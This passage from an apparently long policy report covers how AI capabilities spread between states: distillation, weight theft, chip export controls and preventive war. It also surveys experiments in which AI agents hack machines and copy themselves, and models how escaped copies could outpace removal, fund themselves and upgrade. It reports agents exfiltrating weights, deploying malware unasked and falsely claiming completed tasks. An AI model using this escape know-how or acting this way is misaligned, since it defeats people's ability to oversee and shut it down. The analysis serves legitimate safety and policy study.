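### The Chinese state and its laboratories

Much less is publicly known about the Chinese government's control over China's AI companies. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required providers of influential public AI services to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so China has also regulated release more closely than development.

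Beijing has other means of control. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning body, approves AI data centres and tracks computing capacity, as the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains in his 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control*. A 2017 law obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. State-backed funds have invested in Z.AI, one of the leading developers, and press reports in 2025 described restrictions on foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff.

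Triolo argues that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the armed forces. That may be accurate for 2025, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis, when the government could use its powers quite differently. Triolo himself thinks either the Chinese or the American government might eventually direct scarce chips to one or two favoured companies. No public evidence shows whether Beijing examines unreleased models or keeps copies of their weights, but American officials who plan for the worst will probably assume it can obtain both.

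### How far behind are the followers?

The strongest open-weight models at the end of 2026 are Chinese and trail the best American systems by some months. The most systematic estimates come from Epoch AI, which calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. In October 2025, it had estimated that open-weight models from all countries lagged by about three months on average. The two averages cover different sets of models, so the difference between them is weak evidence about Chinese companies in particular.

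Both figures compare released models. If an American laboratory uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, a competitor that appears seven months behind is nine months behind. Benchmarks may also overstate followers' capabilities, since followers can train for the tests that everyone uses. When the leaders' research is speeding up, the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

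Followers can keep the lag short in several ways. They can have a published or stolen model running within days, while a new employee brings knowledge that may take months to use.

### Published weights

A country or company that is behind can download an open-weight model and use it without paying for the original training run. Once the model has been downloaded, the developer cannot take it back.

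Whoever holds a model still needs chips to run it. Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, consists of about a trillion numbers. At one byte each, they fill a terabyte, so storing them in working memory takes at least thirteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. A company or a university can afford that, but very few can afford to run hundreds of thousands of copies as automated researchers.

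Developers who release a model's weights seldom publish their full training data, and almost never publish the failed experiments that taught them what to avoid. Without these, a follower can still improve the model by training it further, but cannot repeat the process that produced it.

The main limit on publication is the developer's own choice, since a company that publishes its best model gives up its lead. A government could try to forbid publication, but a ban in the United States would have to comply with the constitutional protection of free speech. According to Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, that protection probably covers the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still classify restrictions on releasing open models as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts view with suspicion. A law against publishing research methods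 would be even harder to defend.

Limiting a model's release to approved users does not reliably stop it from spreading. In February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

### Distillation

A follower that cannot obtain a model's weights may still be able to distil it by training another model on its answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's first major reasoning model, compared distillation with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model finds good reasoning by trial and error. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train one version of a small open-weight model, and trained another version on answers from the much stronger R1. Distillation cost less, and the distilled version solved 73% of a set of American competition mathematics problems, compared with 47% for the version trained by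 reinforcement learning.

Distillation can also be very fast. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues trained an existing model on 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's models. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen chips, and the resulting model outperformed an early OpenAI reasoning model at competition mathematics. The existing model must already have had most of this ability, because 1,000 examples are too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch.

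The student model learns to imitate the teacher model on the kinds of question the teacher was asked. It does not get the teacher's weights, and it may do worse on long or unusual tasks that the teacher's answers did not cover. DeepSeek's researchers concluded that going beyond the frontier would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which take a lot of computing power.

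Large-scale distillation looks like ordinary use by many customers. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Developers can close such accounts, limit each customer's queries and hide the model's intermediate reasoning. Tighter restrictions of this kind by OpenAI and Anthropic helped delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

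The surest defence against distillation is to keep the model inside the laboratory, since nobody can distil a system they cannot query. That would protect a lead in self-improvement better than a lead in products, because a company has to sell a product to profit from it but can use its best automated researcher in private.

### Theft of weights and methods

A thief who copies a model's weights gains the model itself, even if the developer has never released it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describe 38 ways an attacker might try to obtain the weights. They define five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop. The resources in the table are order-of-magnitude figures.

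| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources of that attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 and a few days |
| SL2 | A skilled professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 and a few weeks |
| SL3 | A criminal group or a disloyal employee | $1 million, ten experts and several months |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading intelligence service | $10 million, a hundred people and a year |
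| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | $1 billion, a thousand people and several years |

A self-improving AI that might change which state is strongest would attract the most capable state attackers, the kind that RAND's Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop. In 2024, RAND researchers judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, its standard still did not cover state programmes aimed specifically at the company, or sophisticated insiders. Security has presumably improved since then, but AI has also become better at finding weaknesses in software, and attackers can use it too.

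A laboratory can make model weights harder to steal simply by limiting how fast data leaves its secure machines. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights takes more than eleven days to copy, which gives guards time to notice. Anthropic adopted limits on outgoing data in 2025. Such limits do not protect a method, which may fit on one page or in an employee's memory.

A follower that has chips can gain more from stealing a method than from stealing a model. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with technology companies in China. Such files could help a company build better machines for training many models, even though they do not contain a model.

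Stolen weights become outdated as the leader develops new versions, and the thief has to steal each new version unless it can make further progress alone. The leader can slow further thefts by changing its security after it discovers one, but it cannot recall the stolen file and may never learn that someone has a copy.

### Staff and independent discovery

Experienced researchers who change employers take with them knowledge that documents leave out, such as which early signs mean that a training run will fail. For example, former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021. Researchers also move between countries. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent appointed Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist.

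A laboratory that hires someone from another laboratory gains that person's skill and judgement but none of the former employer's weights, code or chips. The new employee needs months to build a team and adapt what they know to different machines. Pay, confidentiality agreements and travel restrictions slow the movement of staff. But California, where the largest American laboratories are, does not enforce most agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor.

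A follower often needs no inside information. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without publishing the training method. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek published R1, which had comparable results on many tests, and described how it was made. OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so other developers knew what to try.

Something similar happened in cybersecurity in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by August OpenAI had evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capability. The two companies use different tests, so this does not show that the models were equal, but it suggests that a monopoly on an important capability can end within months if the follower already has the people and the chips. This can happen even if both companies keep their secrets.

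Perfect security would stop theft, and a ban on sales would stop distillation, but a well-equipped laboratory could still arrive at the same idea independently. A shortage of computing power for experiments slows such a laboratory most.

### Why chips are the easiest input to control

People can share an idea across a border in a conversation, but a large data centre needs tens of thousands of chips, along with buildings and a great deal of electricity. Officials can count chips, track deliveries and refuse export licences. Only one buyer can have a given chip, while many can have copies of the same model weights or use the same methods.

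The supply chain is also very narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. A few governments acting together can therefore restrict the world's supply of these chips, whereas there is no such bottleneck for mathematics or talented graduates.

The United States began restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 and repeatedly tightened the rules. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, but it reversed the ban within months. Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China.

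A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close that route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the machines are, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Moonshot, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

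Longer gaps between releases could increase the lag even if each new model closes the gap as well as before. Suppose that each new Moonshot model, on the day it appears, matches the American frontier of seven months earlier. Just before its next release, the company would be thirteen months behind if it releases a model every six months, and nineteen months behind if it releases one every twelve.

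This forecast comes from people with an interest in the outcome, was made a week after the rule took effect, and assumes a complete loss of access. The rule also arrived at the same time as the American laboratories' campaign against distillation, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused a delay. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the combination as a sudden threat to tactics Chinese developers had long relied on. The two measures also support each other. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that distillation could undercut chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on abilities their American rivals have already paid to create.

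### Do controls create a stronger rival?

Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that the whole policy is counterproductive. He says the controls gave China a reason to build its own supply chain, centred on the technology company Huawei, and have sped up Chinese progress. He says Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, now broadly accepts this. Meanwhile, American and allied suppliers lose sales that would have paid for their research, and China has retaliated by restricting rare earths and other critical minerals.

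Triolo expected in 2025 that both countries would have enough computing power for at least the next two generations of models, and that the pressure on Chinese firms would ease as domestic chips improved. A year and a half later, in November 2026, Moonshot, one of China's strongest laboratories, apparently still depended on foreign machines for half its speed, which counts against the first prediction.

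Triolo's broader argument may still be right over a longer period. Controls can delay a rival at first but strengthen it within ten years, because domestic chipmakers gain guaranteed customers when companies cannot buy foreign chips. According to Triolo, however, some supporters of the controls expected the American advantage to come later, and accepted that it might take a decade to become clear. He replied that AI would probably have reached human level long before then.

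Much of the disagreement about chip controls is about how soon self-improvement will matter. If automated research arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, delaying China by one or two years at that point could be worth more to the United States than permanently losing the Chinese market would cost it. If automated research arrives in the late 2030s, China may by then have its own advanced chip industry, which the controls will have helped to build.

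Triolo argues that the controls have also made it harder to bring China into international work on AI safety, an effect that no estimate of lag includes. A follower outside every agreement may be more dangerous than one that has joined them, even if the first is a year behind and the second only six months.

### Copying a model and copying the process

Having a finished model is different from being able to keep improving it. Someone who steals the best chess program can immediately play as well as its owner. To still have the best program next year, the thief must also be able to improve it.

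Self-improvement requires a capable model, chips for experiments, software that organises thousands of agents, and people who can tell a real advance from an error. Each way of catching up provides only some of these. Published weights provide a model, distillation provides some of a model's abilities, and a new employee brings judgement, but none of them provides a data centre in which to run the experiments.

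Suppose a state steals the weights of an automated researcher but has only a tenth of the leader's chips. If research progress were proportional to computing power, the state would need thirty months to make the advances the leader makes in three. If progress rose only with the square root of computing power, because extra experiments bring diminishing returns, it would need about nine and a half months. In both cases, the state starts level with the leader and then falls behind, unless it can steal the next model too.

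Expertise is a less durable barrier. An AI that can do most of a research team's work has much of that team's skill, and anyone who stole the AI would gain that skill too. As such systems improve, followers need to recruit fewer human experts, and the outcome depends more on chips. This strengthens the case for controlling chips, but it also makes theft more valuable to any state that already has plenty of them. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, but it is far better placed than most countries to exploit a stolen model.

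The leader can protect its methods by publishing little about them. Anthropic, for example, removed details from METR's assessment of the company's research speed. A follower with the weights but without those details would have to learn how best to use the system, although it could ask the system for help.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known example of a state catching up with a secret weapon. The United States tested an atomic bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the American project, had given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy.

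Espionage saved the Soviet Union only about two years in building an atomic bomb, according to estimates reported by the historian David Holloway in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). Without it, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. Soviet physicists were very capable, and they already knew the most important fact, that a bomb would work. What they mainly lacked was uranium. They did not have enough to start a small experimental reactor until December 1946, and their first reactor for producing plutonium did not run until June 1948.

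Much of this nuclear history applies to AI. A public success shows others what is possible, theft saves a competent rival some of the work but not all of it, and the scarcest physical input limits how fast rivals can catch up. In this comparison, chips play the role of uranium, and controlling them delays rivals by a matter of years at most.

A stolen bomb design is only a set of instructions, and the Soviet Union still had to build an industry before it could make a weapon. Stolen model weights are a finished product that will run on chips a state may already own, so the delay after a theft could be days. Chips are also harder to deny to a rival than plutonium, because they are ordinary commercial goods that companies buy by the thousand for harmless purposes.

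The comparison is also weak because a self-improving AI helps to design its successor, while an atomic bomb does not. The Soviet Union built its first bomb four years after the United States and still gained a deterrent, because a few dozen bombs were frightening however many the Americans had. A state that took four years to match a self-improving AI might find that the leader's system was by then very different, and it is unclear whether an older AI would deter anyone.

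Detection would be harder as well. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953. The estimate was four years too late, but the United States discovered the error within weeks, because on 3 September one of its aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test. A new AI model produces no fallout, and although satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply, they cannot show how capable the model inside is.

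## Can an AI system spread through networks by itself?

Theft and imitation require a person who wants the technology, but an AI system could also spread without one if a running agent copied itself from one computer to another. The agent would need access to other machines, a copy of a model that can run on them, and computing power or the money to rent it. It would also have to survive attempts to remove it.

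An agent built on a closed model such as Claude normally cannot access its own weights, which stay on the developer's servers. An agent built on an open-weight model can copy the file it is running from or download it again. In most experiments, the model that spreads is therefore an open-weight one.

### Testing the steps separately

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, setting up copies on new machines, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping control of the machines. It tests these abilities with 20 families of tasks in a sandbox with simulated banks and cloud providers.

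The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or on 9 if only the hardest versions count. The scoring is generous because one success in ten attempts is enough, so a model that succeeds once in fifteen tries would score about 50%. On a real network, unlike in a sandbox, each failed attempt might alert somebody.

In tests designed by Black, Stickland and colleagues, models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at a simulated identity check like those banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

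A model that fails some of these tasks probably can't replicate in the wild, but one that passes them all might still fail to combine them. The scores may also be too low, because some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or reported finishing tasks they had not begun.

### Palisade's chain of copies

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps in sequence. For *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told an agent to break into a particular machine and install a working AI model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered queries.

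| Model | Runs without a refusal | Success in those runs | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 43 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 85 of 127 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |
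| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 of 26 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |

The four Qwen models, which are Chinese and open-weight, had to copy themselves, and all but Qwen3.5-35B succeeded at least once. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they had to install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months therefore measures Claude's improvement at installing another developer's model on a machine it has broken into.

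Palisade's headline figures exclude refusals, which makes a large difference for GPT-5.4 and the biggest Qwen model. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of ability. Refusals are also weak protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs it did not refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Many of the failures after it gained control came from interrupted transfers or from an agent running out of working memory. Better software around the model might fix these problems.

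Palisade also tested whether an agent could spread through a chain of machines. It gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada, and nobody intervened after that. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and Palisade then stopped it. If each step succeeded a third of the time, a chain of three would work about once in 27 tries, so the run shows that such a chain is possible but is little evidence of how often one would succeed. Because the machines were in four countries, cleaning up after such a chain could involve four governments.

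Palisade made the targets deliberately weak. Each had a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the monitoring companies normally install. Each also held login details in a place where real web applications rarely keep them, and the agents were told which machine to attack. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* add that sending more than a hundred gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. One of them, Jeff Watkins, thinks it infeasible for a model as large as Mythos to spread this way. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

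### Why 13,000 copies is an upper bound

Palisade also built a public simulator. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, Claude Opus generated 13,000 copies within twelve hours in the simulation. That is a doubling about every 53 minutes, close to the 30 to 60 minutes that one copy took in the experiment.

The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the laboratory. The model that Opus installed needs two Nvidia H100 chips, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000 chips, all in badly protected machines that the agents had already found. Air and colleagues acknowledge that few servers on the internet have suitable chips, and they think finding vulnerable servers would probably be the main bottleneck.

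Using Opus's success rate for the whole chain is also a problem because Opus installed copies of Qwen, which succeeds much less often. A real chain that began with Opus would slow down after its first step, unless the copies could keep using Opus through Anthropic's service, which Anthropic could cut off.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 machines, all seeded with known weaknesses. After seven days, the worm had copied itself to an average of 62% of the machines.

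### Could cheap devices replace data centres?

The shortage of suitable chips would matter less if a model could run on ordinary household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, splitting a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, or roughly one short sentence a minute.

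A separate test placed an agent on a simulated network of eight small devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from Z.AI, got a working model onto all eight in four of five trials. It installed a much smaller model with eight billion parameters, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. When smaller models acted as the agent, they could carry out individual steps but not complete the sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect smaller models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

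This forecast extrapolates from a test that was easier than real life. The machines required no password, and the researchers had told the agents to spread. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, objected that even so, the experiment did not show what its headline claimed. Anthropic concedes much of this. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the company as saying that the results are an upper bound and that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

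Even so, the study weakens the argument that any escaped system must run in a few data centres where people can find it. Small models on neglected devices would be slow and not very capable, but there might be no central place from which to switch them off.

### When do copies outrun removal?

An escaped AI system can persist only if its copies appear faster than defenders remove them, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of AI systems that could pay for and maintain themselves. If each copy creates *c* new copies a day and defenders remove a fraction *d* of the copies per day, then *N* copies become about *N* × e^((*c* − *d*)*t*) after *t* days.

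Suppose that 100 copies are loose and that each creates 0.5 new copies a day. If defenders remove copies at a rate of 0.3 per copy per day, the number grows at a net rate of 0.2 per copy per day and reaches 100 × e⁶, or about 40,000, after 30 days. If they double the removal rate to 0.6, the number shrinks at a net rate of 0.1 per copy per day, and only about 5 copies remain after 30 days.

Luck matters when there are few copies. With a copying rate of 0.5 and a removal rate of 0.3, a population that starts from a single copy has a 60% chance of dying out, because someone may remove the first few copies before they multiply. A population of 100 has almost no chance of dying out at the same rates. What happens in the first days therefore affects the population's survival much more than what happens later.

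In practice, removal may be slow. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If companies removed the intruder as soon as they noticed it, the removal rate would be about 0.07 per copy per day, and each copy would need to find only one new machine every two weeks to keep the number of copies from falling. But the ten-day median describes intrusions in general, and an AI model that occupies expensive chips around the clock should be easier to notice than an intruder who reads a few emails.

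In practice, neither rate would stay constant. Copies would take longer to find new machines as the easy targets ran out, and one software update might remove thousands of copies at once. But updates rarely reach old household devices, so a few copies left on them could start spreading again.

### Paying the bills

An agent pays nothing for hijacked machines but may lose them at any moment. It could instead rent computers, but its income must at least cover the rent. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Air and colleagues put the rent of a chip that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1–2 an hour, or $168–336 a week. At the lowest rate, the blogging agent might barely have covered the rent for one copy of itself, but not two.

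In 2025, agents could not do most better-paid work, and they completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects in one benchmark. Models have improved a great deal since then, and some providers accept cryptocurrency without requiring a bank account, so lack of money is probably a weaker barrier than it was. An agent also doesn't need to earn money if a criminal group pays for its machines.

### Has the judgement of February 2026 held up?

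Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". They said agents consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, and that persistence had appeared only in certain laboratory settings. Their evidence on replication came largely from RepliBench, and the best model tested in it was already a year old.

Part of that judgement is now out of date. Within three months Palisade had demonstrated the complete sequence, from break-in to copying, and by June a worm had operated for a week without human help. But all these systems spread on machines that researchers had prepared for them. No published experiment has shown an AI system surviving for long against people trying to remove it, although models did break into real companies' systems during tests in 2026.

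*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, is more cautious still and calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. This assessment is based on two studies from 2025, one of them RepliBench, so it is a better guide to the models of 2025 than to those of late 2026.

Even a system that is able to spread will do so only if it tries. Palisade told its agents to spread, and the AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations up to 2025. Other experiments have produced such attempts under particular conditions. In one cited by Air and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents describing plans to make it comply with harmful requests. The rate without those documents was 0.5%.

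Agents had a more ordinary motive in an Anthropic experiment that SecurityWeek reported in August 2026. Three agents running the same Claude model each had to rewrite a shared program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each concluded that the others were deliberately blocking its work. They disabled one another's accounts and deployed self-replicating malware. The malware did not contain the model, but the agents deployed it without being asked, while trying to finish a programming job.

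The largest developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic removed it from one set of capability thresholds in 2026, and OpenAI now treats it as a research topic that does not delay a release.

### Could an escaped copy keep improving?

An AI system needs far less hardware to keep running than to improve itself. Qwen3.6-27B runs on one data-centre chip, while training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of chips. The largest models are hard even to run outside a data centre. Nolan reports that some may have more than five trillion parameters, about 185 times as many as Qwen3.6-27B.

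Hijacked household devices would hardly close this gap. Two million of them would together equal about 40 H100 chips, according to an estimate from Anthropic's study reported by 华尔街见闻. One real criminal network controlled that many devices at its peak. In METR's 2024 analysis of rogue AI, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, a dangerous scale begins above 10,000 H100s, and METR's researchers disagreed about whether rogue agents would ever reach it. Matching 10,000 H100s would take 500 million devices at Anthropic's ratio. Renting the chips instead would cost roughly $600,000 to $960,000 a day at the prices Palisade gives.

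An escaped system would also have to train across scattered machines. Chips normally exchange results after every training step, which may last only seconds, so developers put them in one building and connect them with very fast cables. For a model with ten billion parameters, one exchange could involve ten gigabytes, which would take about 13 minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection.

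Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that cut communication about 500-fold by having each group of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100s across three continents.

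Training runs spread over the internet are still small. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest used about a thousandth of the computing power of the leading training runs. The gap was narrowing roughly fourfold a year, and at that pace it would close in about five years. These projects also had willing participants, good chips and engineers who could restart a failed machine. An escaped system would lose machines without warning and would have to hide a steady flow of data between the rest.

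It could still improve in ways that take less computing power. When the small models in Anthropic's study left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, without retraining. A system with a few good chips could also train an existing model further, as *s1* did. But these gains would probably run out unless the underlying model improved too. Qu and colleagues add that agents that modify themselves often get worse at things they could do before, and an escaped agent would have no staff to notice the decline.

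An escaped agent could upgrade itself most easily by downloading a newer open-weight model that someone else had trained, and passing on its instructions and notes to it. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the previous machine, without anyone suggesting it. An agent that upgraded this way would improve as fast as published models do, and stay some months behind the leading laboratories.

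An agent that gained unauthorised use of its own developer's data centre would have the newest weights, the training software and tens of thousands of chips in one place, and it would not need to send anything across the internet. It would also be easier to shut down, since one company controls all the machines. But the company would have to notice, and its off switch would have to work, which OpenAI's failed to do in September.

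## Could one country's exclusive control provoke an attack?

Even if the off switch works and nobody steals the weights, one country's exclusive control of a self-improving AI gives its rivals a new reason to be afraid. They see a government about to gain a power that they cannot match and may never again be able to resist. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare that country's position with that of the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

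A state that expects a rival to dominate it permanently may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance of winning. Political scientists call this a preventive attack. Tight containment can make such an attack more tempting, because a rival that cannot copy or steal the leading system has fewer peaceful ways to keep up. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the resulting dilemma for any American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Rivals may keep pace with the project if they can spy on it, and may attack it if they can't.

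### Why a promise may not be enough

The leading country could promise to leave its rivals alone, but such promises can fail for a reason that James Fearon, a political scientist who doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence, explained in his 1995 article "Rationalist explanations for war". War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to respect that settlement once it could demand more. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

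Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 now and 10 later. The weaker state would win a war with probability 0.5 now, but only 0.1 later, once its rival has the better AI. War does 0.1 worth of damage to the weaker state whenever it happens, and the winner takes everything in dispute.

If the weaker state attacks now, it has an even chance of winning both the present good, worth 1, and the later good, worth 10, so it can expect 0.5 × 11 − 0.1 = 5.4. If it waits, its rival can concede at most the whole present good now. A later war would bring the weaker state only 0.1 × 10 − 0.1 = 0.9, so its rival would have no reason to offer more than that later. Waiting therefore yields at most 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

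To make waiting as attractive as war, the rival would have to hand over at least 4.4 of the later 10. It might sincerely promise to do so, since both sides would gain by avoiding a war. But by then the rival would be the stronger state, 0.9 would be enough to keep the peace, and nobody could make it hand over the remaining 3.5.

This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that a war now also settles the later dispute. If an attack won only the present good and didn't stop the rival's rise, the weaker state would get 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 from attacking, plus the 0.9 it could get later anyway. That total of 1.3 is less than it would get by waiting. The second is that the rival can concede all of the present good but nothing that would still benefit the weaker state later. If the rival could hand over a copy of the AI, for example, the weaker state might not fall behind and so could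 safely wait.

Nuclear weapons change the result by making war much more destructive. If the damage to the weaker state is 5, attacking now yields only 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. It would not fight later either, because it would expect to lose more than it gained, so it might get nothing then. But it can still get 1 now if its rival concedes the present good. With these numbers, attacking is better only when the damage is less than 4.5.

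| | Attack now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| War costs 0.1 and settles both periods | 5.4 | At most 1.9 |
| War costs 0.1 and settles only the present | 1.3 | At most 1.9 |
| War costs 5 and settles both periods | 0.5 | At most 1 |

Peace still requires a concession in the nuclear case, because a weaker state that received less than 0.5 now would do better to fight, despite the losses from a nuclear war.

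A frightened state would look for a less destructive kind of attack. Katzke and Futerman point out that it might expect a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres to stay limited. Suppose the state would suffer a loss of 50 from a nuclear war but only 0.1 from a strike that stayed limited, and that such a strike would stop the rival's rise just as well as a war. Given the other figures above, the strike would be worth the risk if the chance of nuclear escalation was below about 9%, but leaders in a crisis could hardly tell a 5% chance from a 15% one.

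A promise about AI would be especially hard to keep because the shift in power could be so large. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney finds it difficult to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining a decisive lead that would bind it afterwards, when other countries could no longer put pressure on it. He considers giving the AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments and having it block any attempt to build a new AI without that rule. China would have to confirm that the rule existed and would survive each round of self-improvement, and American leaders might not want to limit themselves this way.

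Public statements can add to rivals' fears. In 2024 Dario Amodei wrote that democracies might use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman cite such language as a clear reason for China and Russia to worry. However, even a country with a decisive lead would have reasons not to try to dominate others. Delaney observes that a confrontation with China could reduce US trade and growth, and could put US cities at some risk if part of the Chinese nuclear arsenal survived. The leader might leave its rivals alone out of self-interest, but they would be relying on its judgement of those interests.

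### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, wrote a proposal with Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They think states can use the threat of attack as a deterrent. They expect that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain a decisive lead, and that this threat should deter states from seeking one. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists.

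The threat would escalate in steps, each giving the target another chance to stop. Intelligence agencies would begin by spying on a developer to learn what it was building. They could then secretly sabotage a training run or steal the weights. If that failed, they could openly use cyberweapons against data centres or the power plants that supply them. The next step would be to attack the same targets with missiles or bombs, although the authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Further escalation could include large-scale attacks on many data centres, or threats against things unrelated to AI.

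MAIM relies mainly on what strategists call deterrence by denial, in which rivals threaten to make a project fail before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Under MAIM, rivals have two reasons to act. A leader that keeps control of a superintelligence could dominate them, and one that loses control could destroy them along with itself. Better containment would address only the second concern.

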